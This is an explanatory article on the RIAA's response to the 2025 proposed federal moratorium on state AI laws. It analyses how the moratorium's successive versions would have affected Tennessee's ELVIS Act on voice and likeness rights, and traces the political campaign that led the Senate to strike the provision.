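# The RIAA's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

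## The RIAA and the state voice laws before May 2025

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) is the trade body of record labels in the United States. In 2025 it opposed a provision in a federal budget bill, usually called the moratorium, that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium included in May. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The RIAA was concerned about a small group of state laws that let people control the use of their own voice and likeness, especially Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which it had campaigned to pass.

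The RIAA has several hundred member companies, its chairman and chief executive, Mitch Glazier, told a Senate subcommittee on 21 May 2025 (*Statement of Mitch Glazier*). They include the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, and independents such as Concord. The RIAA claims that its members create, manufacture or distribute nearly 85% of the legitimate recorded music produced and sold in the US, a figure the trade site Music Business Worldwide repeats. Any label that a major distributes in the US is already a member, according to the RIAA's page for applicants. The RIAA represents companies rather than singers, though the two have mostly wanted the same thing on voice cloning.

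Labels care about voices because copyright, the law they normally rely on, does not cover them. In April 2023 an anonymous song called "Heart on My Sleeve" went viral, with more than 15 million social media views and some 600,000 plays on Spotify. The vocals sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, but neither had sung on it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with this case in its report on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Copyright protects a recording and the song on it. A label may therefore have a claim if somebody copies its recordings to build a voice clone, but it has no copyright claim over the cloned voice itself. A federal appeals court settled the point in 1988, in Bette Midler's suit against Ford over an advertisement that used a soundalike: "A voice is not copyrightable."

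Midler still won her appeal, under California law. Most states recognise a "right of publicity", which lets people stop others from exploiting their identity, usually in advertising or on merchandise. Tennessee rewrote its law on this right.

### What the ELVIS Act changed

Tennessee's legislature passed the state's older statute, the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, largely so that Elvis Presley's estate could keep controlling his publicity rights after his death, as the law professor Jennifer Rothman explains (Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*). The act covered a person's name, photograph and likeness, but not their voice. It also applied only to uses in advertising, merchandise or fundraising, so it would not cover a fake song.

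The new law's full name is the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, and its text is the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024). It adds "voice" to the list and defines it as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the actual voice or a simulation. The old liability for advertising and similar uses stays. Beside it the Act creates two new grounds for a lawsuit:

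- A person is liable for publishing, performing, distributing, transmitting or otherwise making available to the public someone's voice or likeness, knowing that the individual did not authorise the use. No commercial purpose is necessary.
- A person is liable for supplying an algorithm, software, tool or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, again with knowledge that there was no authorisation.

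The clause that matters most to the RIAA's members, near the end, allows labels to sue over their artists' voices. Either the company or the artist may bring the action if the company has a contract for the recording artist's exclusive services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings.

A marked-up copy on Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024) shows that most of the remedies come from the 1984 statute. A court can order the defendant to stop, have the offending material impounded or destroyed, and award actual damages plus any profits from the use. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanour. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported fines of $50,000 per instance for supplying a cloning service in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*, but the enacted text contains no such sum. The rights last for ten years after death and then for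 as long as the heirs keep exploiting them commercially. The exceptions cover news and sports coverage, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, portrayals of real people in films, and fleeting uses, but each applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The Act took effect on 1 July 2024.

In a hypothetical case, a country singer in Nashville has an exclusive recording contract with a label. A small website sells access to a model whose only function is to sing in her voice. A fan pays for access, writes a new song, has the model perform it and uploads the result to a streaming service.

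The fan wrote the song himself and copied none of the singer's recordings, so copyright is of little use against him. Under the ELVIS Act, she can sue him because he made a simulation of her voice available to the public knowing that she had not agreed. She can also sue the website's operator if it knew she had not agreed, since the site's product exists to produce one identifiable person's voice. Her label can bring either suit in its own name. If she had no label and no exclusive distributor, only she could sue.

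The streaming service that distributes the song is harder to hold liable, because it must know that the singer did not authorise the use. In practice, that probably means it is liable only after somebody complains. A company with a general music generator that can imitate her would probably not be covered by the tool provision, because imitating her is not the generator's primary purpose. The outcome is less clear for a website that offers several hundred named singers, and a court would have to decide whether its purpose is to produce the voice of any "particular" one of them.

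### How it passed

Governor Bill Lee announced the bill in Nashville on 10 January 2024, before a crowd from the music business. Glazier was in effect the master of ceremonies and spent nearly five minutes naming the institutions, labels and musicians in the room, according to WPLN, the local public radio station (*Tennessee proposal aims to protect musicians from AI voice impersonation*). The Tennessee Governor's Office's announcement, *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024), named about twenty supporting organisations, and the RIAA was not among them. It also made an economic case, stating that music supported more than 61,617 jobs in the state and contributed $5.8 billion to its output.

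On 13 February, Jessie Richard, the RIAA's senior vice president of public policy, testified for the bill before a House subcommittee, alongside the singer and actor Chrissy Metz and the songwriter Jamie Moore. The subcommittee approved it unanimously, according to the Nashville Songwriters Association International's *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum in Tennessee House* (2024). According to the Recording Academy, RIAA representatives were also among nearly 60 music advocates who met legislators on a day of committee hearings. The House then passed the bill 93–0 and the Senate passed it 30–0. Lee signed it on 21 March, ten weeks after the launch, at a Nashville honky-tonk with Glazier present.

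It is hard to say how much the RIAA contributed to the ELVIS Act's passage. The governor proposed the bill, the majority leaders of both chambers sponsored it, nearly every music organisation in the state supported it, and nobody voted against it. The RIAA clearly organised and testified for it. In the RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024), Glazier looked forward to "additional states and the US Congress moving quickly" to do the same.

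### The objection: too broad

Almost nobody objected to protecting voices as such. Rothman called that part useful and uncontroversial, and thought Tennessee's judge-made law probably protected voices already. She objected to the rest of the bill. Its new liability for making a voice or likeness available applies in any context, so on its face it covers news reports, documentaries and books. The bill also narrowed the exceptions. The 1984 law allowed use in news or sports coverage outright, but the new one allows it only to the extent that the First Amendment protects it, and a defendant may not know whether it does until a court has ruled.

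Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that the Act is not limited to AI or to deception. He told Billboard in *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024) that it seems to cover a singer in an Elvis tribute band who really does sound like Elvis. He also imagined being liable for sending a friend an unflattering photograph of Presley that the estate disliked. The Act's text supports the first example better than the second. "Voice" includes any recognisable simulation, and a tribute singer performs one in public knowing that he has no permission. But "likeness" still has its 1984 definition, the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", which hardly describes sending a photograph to a friend.

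Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, said that the law would discourage films and television programmes about real people and events, as Al-Sibai reported.

Richard answered the free-speech objection in her testimony, which NSAI quoted. She argued that opponents who asked for categorical exemptions wanted to use other people's voices in ways the First Amendment does not protect, and that their economic interest in that unprotected speech should not outweigh a person's basic rights. This is a fair reply to a studio that wants a blanket exemption, but a much weaker one to a tribute singer, who would have to establish his constitutional defence in court without a studio's legal department. According to *From Graceland to Capitol Hill*, a law firm's review, no court had issued an opinion on the Act by the end of its first year, so it was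 still unclear how broadly the Act applied when the moratorium came before Congress.

### Other states

Tennessee protected voices more broadly than other states, some of which had acted earlier. The U.S. Copyright Office's descriptions of state laws as of July 2024 show why those other states' laws might not cover a cloned song.

California's statute names the voice and protects it for 70 years after death, but only against commercial use. In Midler's case, the court read the statute as covering her actual voice, not an imitation. She won under the state's common law, which barred deliberately imitating a widely known professional singer's distinctive voice "in order to sell a product". That rule applies poorly to a fake song that advertises nothing. In July 2024, California's legislature was considering AB 1836, a bill to create liability for digital replicas of the dead.

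Illinois protected more than most states did. Its law covered any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener, which plainly includes a voice. Like California's law, though, it was aimed at commercial uses.

New York and Louisiana had gone further, with provisions specifically for digital replicas, but these are narrow. New York's protects dead performers from replicas used as fictional characters in scripted audiovisual works or used in live musical performances. Louisiana's protects living professional performers from replicas in scripted audiovisual works and live drama. Neither provision covers "Heart on My Sleeve", an anonymous sound recording that imitated two living men.

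Some states, including Maryland and North Carolina, had no right of publicity. For a label with artists and listeners in every state, Tennessee's law was therefore the most valuable of the state laws but still limited.

### The NO FAKES Act

To address the gaps, the RIAA backed a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis reintroduced it on 9 April 2025, and a bipartisan group reintroduced it in the House.

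The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) would give every individual a national right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. As in Tennessee, those who knowingly publish an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would suppliers of tools designed primarily to clone specific people, and a label with an exclusive contract could sue. Unlike Tennessee's statute, the bill covers only replicas that are "computer-generated" and "highly realistic", which excludes tribute singers. Its exceptions for news, documentary and parody, also unlike Tennessee's, mostly do not depend on a First Amendment ruling. A living person could not permanently transfer the right and could license it for at most ten years, whereas Tennessee's statute calls its rights freely assignable.

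The bill also includes a notice-and-takedown procedure, which the ELVIS Act lacks. An artist or label could send a platform a notice, and the platform would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Services built mainly around user uploads would also have to remove later uploads of the same file. A platform that complied would not be liable for damages, but one that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, or the actual damages and profits if those were higher.

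This explains much of why the RIAA wanted a federal law when it already had Tennessee's. Glazier stressed to the senators that under the bill, victims could have a deepfake removed without hiring a lawyer or going to court. He also made a trade argument, that because American voices are the most popular in the world, the United States has the most to lose if it signals that taking them is acceptable. The Copyright Office had given a simpler reason the year before, that under state law a remedy depends on where the victim lives or where the use took place. The bill also had unusually broad support for a rule on AI. According to the RIAA (2025), OpenAI, Google, IBM and all three major record companies backed it.

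The RIAA still needed the state laws. The bill would have preserved any claim over digital replicas that state law already allowed on 2 January 2025, including claims under the ELVIS Act. It was also not yet law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee did not advance it until 2026 (RIAA, 2026). In the spring of 2025, a singer whose voice had been cloned, or her label, therefore had to rely on state law.

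## What the moratorium said and what it would have done to the ELVIS Act

The wording of the moratorium in the budget bill kept changing between May and the end of June 2025, and each version would have affected the ELVIS Act differently. The House passed an outright ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then proposed a shorter version that named voice and likeness laws among its exemptions.

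### The House ban

Section 43201 of the House bill would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. It would also have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

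The moratorium defined its terms broadly. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any hardware, tool, utility or data system that uses AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system was a process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A voice-cloning program fits easily within the first two definitions.

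States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to ease the adoption of AI, for example by speeding up permits. They could also have enforced laws that placed no substantive requirement on AI, but the text counted "civil liability" as a substantive requirement. A requirement was allowed if federal law imposed it, or if it came from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. The ban also did not apply to any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty, an exception the House added shortly before the vote.

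The moratorium's exceptions were carelessly drafted. The word "and" joined the conditions about a law's purpose, substantive requirements and fees, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. Hardly any ordinary law would qualify, since legislatures do not write fraud or negligence laws to promote AI. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated generally applicable laws as a separate exception. A court would probably have agreed, because the literal reading would have exempted almost no laws.

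### The Senate's "temporary pause"

The House text was unlikely to survive in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not affect the budget or affects it only incidentally to a policy aim. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The ban on state enforcement did not depend on any spending, since the $500 million in the House text was for federal computers.

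Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore moved the moratorium into the statute that governs BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme. His text of 5 June, which appears in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the programme and barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to a state that enforced AI laws. The prohibition hardly changed, but the text dropped the exception for criminal penalties. The exception for generally applicable laws no longer required equal treatment of comparable systems, and it now included "a body of common law", meaning law developed through judges' decisions, as an example.

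That version still read much like a free-standing ban, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Center for American Progress. On 25 June the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", kept its ten-year length, and limited it to states that received BEAD commitments after enactment. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved the rewritten provision. A day later the parliamentarian asked for another rewrite, because it was unclear whether a state that broke the condition would lose access to the new $500 million or to the whole $42.45 billion programme. The Senate released a new draft on 27 June, and the parliamentarian approved that too.

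Cruz maintained that the pause was voluntary. A state would have to accept it only if it took some of the new $500 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. By that account, Tennessee could have kept the ELVIS Act in full force by declining the money. Of the $500 million, $25 million was for negotiating bulk contracts, and the rest would have averaged less than $10 million a state.

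*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that states could lose more. Another clause let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from states that did not comply, and that clause covered all $42.45 billion in broadband funding. A state that accepted a small part of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident, could therefore lose its entire broadband grant. Refusing the new money was safer, but if the department took back a state's older grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the pause to get the money again.

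### The Blackburn-Cruz revision

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, wanted the ELVIS Act left alone. She and Cruz agreed on an amendment that would have cut the pause to five years and lengthened the exception for generally applicable laws. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists it as submitted on 29 June and withdrawn on 1 July.

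*Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a press release from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, quotes the new exception for generally applicable laws. Its examples include laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and "rights of publicity, protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". But the exception covered only laws that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", in order "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law.

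### Suspension and private lawsuits

Under all of these texts, the ELVIS Act would have stayed on the books, and Tennessee could have enforced it again once the period ended. Haykel wrote of laws being "voided", which overstates the formal effect. In practice, the difference would have meant little to the Nashville singer in the earlier example, whose voice a fan cloned for a new song. The singer would have had to wait until 2035 to sue under the Act over a song that was on streaming services in 2026.

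It was also unclear whether the moratorium applied to private lawsuits. It barred enforcement by a "State", whereas the ELVIS Act relies mainly on lawsuits by artists and labels. A singer suing under the Act could argue that the moratorium did not apply to her because she is not a state. The funding condition in the Senate text gives this argument some support, since it would be odd for Tennessee to lose broadband money over a lawsuit that a record label chose to bring.

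The contrary argument is probably stronger, because she would need a court to impose liability under Tennessee's statute, and the moratorium listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not place on AI. Cantwell's office also assumed that the moratorium would apply to private suits. The office's examples included families' claims against TikTok and a Washington State law that lets candidates sue over election deepfakes.

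Companies would probably not have had to wait for the Commerce Department to act. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that a company could rely on the moratorium in court, because courts had allowed private parties to enforce similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A company could ask a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable against it, or raise the moratorium as a defence once the state had sued. Arnold and Bullock had suits by states in mind, but the operator of the website that cloned the singer's voice would surely have tried the same defence against her. They also thought that letting companies enforce the moratorium was a further breach of the Byrd rule, because a grant can be conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its laws, but not on a right for outside companies to sue.

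### Whether the ELVIS Act regulates AI

A court that reached the substance of the website operator's defence would first have to decide whether the ELVIS Act regulates AI systems. The provision on cloning tools very likely does, because it restricts the operator's AI software by making the operator liable for supplying it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wrote that the provision "takes direct aim at AI platforms".

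The claim against the fan is different because the Act makes him liable for publishing a recognisable voice, however he produced it. Haykel raised this distinction between AI systems and their outputs when discussing a Wisconsin law on political advertisements, and thought it might take such laws outside the moratorium. The distinction is reasonable, but "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" is broad language, and a ban on publishing a model's output limits what people can do with the model.

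If the Act did regulate AI, the next question was whether it was generally applicable. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) could say for certain only that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. It gave the ELVIS Act as an example of a harder case, in which a law does not mention AI but legislators clearly wrote it with AI in mind.

On its wording alone, the Act's tool provision would probably satisfy even the House's requirement of equal treatment. It covers any "technology, service, or device", so a conventional program built to imitate one singer would be just as unlawful as an AI model. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* notes that the definition of "voice" may also cover human imitators. Critics had complained about that breadth in 2024, but in a dispute over the moratorium it would have been Tennessee's best evidence that the Act was not an AI law.

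The Act's history supports the opposite reading, since the governor had announced it as a response to AI. Haykel rated it as "possibly" voided, the middle of his three grades, and said a court would have to decide whether to consider only the 2024 amendments or the whole publicity statute, which dates from 1984. The amendments alone might look like an AI law, but if the court considered the whole statute, Tennessee could say that it had merely closed a loophole in an old intellectual property right.

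Under the House text, a prosecutor could still have pursued the fan even if the singer could not, because unauthorised use of a voice is also a misdemeanour in Tennessee. The Senate text dropped the exception that allowed this but expressly protected common law, so a claim like Bette Midler's would have been safer than one under the ELVIS Act. However, such a claim suits advertisements better than fake songs, and the singer's label could not have relied on the ELVIS Act's clause allowing it to sue in its own name.

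"The text as written does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," Cruz said in late June, before the revision, in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, this was because the programme would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws, including those on intellectual property. The wording of the June text supports him more than it supports his critics, but "in any way" was too strong, because a court would have had to decide whether the Act was neutral.

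### The burden test

The revision nearly settled that point in Tennessee's favour by naming voice laws as examples of generally applicable laws. But it also added the burden test, and Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, another commentary published that evening, that the ELVIS Act would probably fail it.

They argued first that the test applied to every law on the list. A comma separates the test from the last item, common law, which suggests the test does not apply to that item alone. It would also make little sense to test only common law, which is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. They then argued that the ELVIS Act does burden AI disproportionately, because it targets almost exclusively AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect.

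The comma is weak evidence, and Cantwell's office printed the clause without it. The end of the clause is better evidence for Arnold and Bullock's reading. It refers to the purpose of "the law or regulation", the words that open the list, so the test seems to cover everything in between.

EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, agreed that laws protecting people from AI often burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June. They said the ELVIS Act was "certain to have a disproportionate impact on AI" because Tennessee had written it in direct response to AI cloning. The signatories included the Music Artists Coalition, the Future of Music Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists, but not the RIAA. The coalition also objected that states would have to prove their laws passed the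 test, although the clause Cantwell quoted does not specify who must prove what.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the revision only clarified what was already exempt. It dismissed the supposed loophole and instead expected states to abuse the exemption by passing AI rules under other names. It did not explain what purpose the burden test served, if not to narrow the exemption.

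Tennessee's stronger answer would have been that the clause on disproportionate burdens could be read as comparing a law's burden on AI with the law's purpose. The critics compared it with the burden on other technologies. On Tennessee's reading, the ELVIS Act would have had a good chance of surviving, because it is limited to knowing misuse and to tools built mainly to clone particular people. It would also have been strange for Congress to exempt voice laws by name and disqualify the best-known one in the same sentence.

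The critics were probably right that the test applied to the ELVIS Act, but it is much less clear that the Act would have failed it. The revision still gave the website operator an argument that was unavailable under the earlier Senate text, which exempted generally applicable laws without any test of burden. Arnold and Bullock thought litigation was almost certain, and a singer without a label would have had to pay for it herself.

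### The case for a moratorium

The moratorium's supporters were mostly concerned with other laws. They feared that companies would face different AI rules in every state, and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, made this argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told an IAPP event that legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months. He thought a patchwork of state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging". Cruz said the United States would lose its lead over China if a single state could set the rules for the whole country.

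Some opponents accepted part of this. Haykel agreed that a federal law overriding state AI rules could help small companies and simplify compliance, but he objected that the moratorium would remove state protections without adding federal ones. Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy regulator, told the IAPP that there was "nothing to fall back on". R Street replied that Congress could use the five years to work out a sensible approach with the states.

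The Senate version also had trouble delivering what its supporters wanted. As the coalition's letter pointed out, if the pause was voluntary, states with AI laws and healthy budgets could decline the money, and the patchwork would remain. Yet on the same day that Cruz released a text he described as optional, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American Progress took this as a sign that the Commerce Department might press every state to accept.

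The argument for one national rule on voice cloning was good, and the RIAA had been making it in support of the NO FAKES Act. But the moratorium did not include that act or any other federal protection for voices. If it had suspended the ELVIS Act, singers and labels in Tennessee would have lost their new rights to sue without gaining a federal one.

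## The campaign against the moratorium and the Senate vote, May to July 2025

State attorneys general were among the first to object. On 16 May 2025, six days before the House vote, 40 of them from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium. They represented 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee led the letter with colleagues from Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). The attorneys general wrote, in a passage quoted by the Nashville Scene, that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" against known harms from AI. When Skrmetti announced the letter, he spoke of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law but did not mention musicians or the ELVIS Act.

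### The hearing of 21 May

Glazier had an obvious chance to object five days later, on the day before the House vote, when he and the country singer Martina McBride testified about deepfakes to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blackburn chaired. Both argued for the NO FAKES Act. McBride feared that somebody might use her voice in songs that belittle or justify domestic abuse, a subject she has sung about for years. She also told the senators about a fan who had sold a house and sent the money to an impostor posing as her.

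Neither of them mentioned the moratorium in their spoken testimony or answers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). Glazier did not mention it in his written statement either.

Others at the hearing did criticize the moratorium. Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said the House provision would discourage AI companies from putting safety first. Justin Brookman, a consumer advocate at Consumer Reports, called a moratorium "the wrong idea". He was the witness who defended performers' state protections against it, listing the co-opting of performers' identities among the harms that states had tried to address.

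Senator Amy Klobuchar, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, then warned that the moratorium would stop laws like Tennessee's. Blackburn agreed. She said Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act's protections, and that until Congress passed a law that preempted the states, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things".

Glazier answered five questions that afternoon, one of which came close to the subject of the moratorium. Klobuchar asked what would happen if Congress did nothing for years after the Take It Down Act, a new law against intimate deepfakes. He replied that Congress had "a very small window" to act and that the NO FAKES Act was the way to use it. The RIAA's press release about the hearing, *Country Music Icon Martina McBride Appears Before Senate* (2025), was also limited to that bill.

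A simple explanation for this is that the hearing was about the NO FAKES Act, which Glazier had come to promote. He may also have wanted to protect the bill's coalition, which included Google and OpenAI. YouTube's witness, Suzana Carlos, praised the bill because it would replace a "patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks", and the moratorium's supporters made the same complaint about state AI laws generally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the moratorium, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. Attacking the moratorium at that hearing could have started an argument among the bill's backers. The two campaigns did conflict, but it is a guess that this influenced Glazier.

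### The Human Artistry Campaign's letter

The music industry made its main written objection on 23 May, the day after the House vote, in a letter from the Human Artistry Campaign titled *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The campaign is a coalition of creative-industry bodies, and 33 of its members signed the letter, which was addressed to the Senate's two party leaders. The signatories included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians, the Recording Academy, and A2IM, which represents independent record labels.

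The signatories warned that the House provision would put state laws against "invasive AI deepfakes" at risk, though they did not name the ELVIS Act. They gave more space to laws that would make technology companies disclose what they had used to train their models. They argued that without such laws, artists would find it difficult or impossible to prove that a company had copied their work. They accepted that a uniform national standard could be useful, but said that Congress typically enacts federal protections before it overrides state ones.

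The RIAA belongs to the campaign but did not sign the letter. This is weak evidence that it disagreed, because most members did not sign either. The campaign had more than 180 member organisations in 34 countries, and many of the foreign ones had little reason to write to the US Senate. Still, the record labels' trade bodies that signed were those representing independent labels.

The musicians' union continued its campaign in June. AFM's *Eliminate State AI Regulation Ban from Reconciliation Bill* (2025) asked members to email their senators. The RIAA also made a public statement on AI that month, on 11 June, but it was about a copyright lawsuit rather than the moratorium. RIAA (2025) welcomed the suit, which Disney and Universal had brought against the image generator Midjourney, and Glazier accused "short-sighted AI companies" of stealing human work.

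### Republicans against the moratorium

On 18 June Cantwell and Blackburn held a joint press conference with Skrmetti and Nick Brown, Washington State's Democratic attorney general. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025) gives the full transcript. Three of the four speakers named the ELVIS Act. Cantwell described it as one of hundreds of state laws that the moratorium would erase. Blackburn said that a moratorium "would prohibit our state from implementing that work". She argued that a great deal could happen to an artist in ten years, including the creation of "an entire virtual you".

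Skrmetti cited the Act as an example of states trying to keep up with the technology, but he spent longer on price-fixing, describing cases in which he said meat producers and landlords had used AI to collude. He thought his state's ordinary consumer laws probably fell within the moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws, but that technology companies would argue otherwise whenever a product contained AI. Brown listed Washington laws on election deepfakes, fabricated sexual images and forged digital likenesses, and said the moratorium would invalidate all of them.

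Blackburn left before reporters could ask questions, according to the Nashville Scene. She was in an awkward position because she supported the rest of the budget bill and President Trump wanted it by 4 July.

Other Republicans made her position easier to hold. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the provision intact. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. On 26 June eight Republican state legislators, including Tennessee state senator Bo Watson, held their own press conference, according to MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, written for Americans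 for Responsible Innovation.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, organised Republican governors against the moratorium. She wrote to the leaders of both chambers in the last week of June, and 17 Republican governors in all opposed the provision, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. She objected on grounds of public safety and fairness. Arkansas had recently passed its own AI laws, including one on sexually explicit images of real people.

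### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

In the week of the legislators' press conference, Blackburn also privately offered Cruz a pause of two years instead of ten, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered-down state AI pause* (2025). Her draft would have exempted existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act, as well as civil torts and laws on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said she still opposed the provision and did not plan to offer the draft as an amendment.

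Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, was trying to get the two of them to agree. He told Privacy Daily on 26 June that Blackburn thought the text "may deny copyright protections". The ELVIS Act is not a copyright law, but Graham had evidently understood that her objection was about artists.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on the five-year pause, which exempted voice laws only if they met the burden test. Her own draft would have exempted every existing state AI law, but the agreed text gave companies a way to challenge the law she most wanted to protect.

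Opponents noticed the burden test within hours. On Monday, Cantwell's office collected their reactions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which included no quote from the RIAA. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that a loophole in the deal meant the moratorium would still apply to many laws, "even the ELVIS Act", and the coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same point in its letter. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, complained that the senators had not consulted it on the text. The Writers Guild of America East told people to call their senators.

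Songwriters of North America also wrote to senators that day. Its executive director, McAnally (2025), rejected "the recently proposed compromise" and every other version of the moratorium. She wrote that state legislation had been the only immediate way for many songwriters to fight unauthorised use of their work and identities. She wanted the states to keep their powers until Congress enacted enforceable federal protections. Like the Human Artistry Campaign, she defended state laws in general and did not mention Tennessee's.

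### The collapse and the vote

Meanwhile, two of Trump's allies were attacking the deal from the right. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Tina Nguyen's report for The Verge, gives the fullest account. Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist who thought the compromise was worse than the original, called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at eight on Monday morning and asked for an hour on Bannon's programme, *War Room*. They spent much of the day urging viewers to call their senators, and Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

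Bannon also spoke to Blackburn that morning. He says he told her that his audience would support her and that she did not have to compromise. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had changed her mind. Two hours later she confirmed that she was abandoning the deal, which had lasted about a day, and said that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

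By Nguyen's count, that left the Senate split about 50–50, because two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the moratorium and the Democrats were expected to vote together. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then co-sponsored the amendment, which probably gave it a majority. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists her as the third sponsor.

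Cruz's remaining hope was support from Trump, who, according to Cruz, had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis says he urged Trump to stay neutral. Lobbyists expected a public endorsement at one in the morning, but Trump did not give one.

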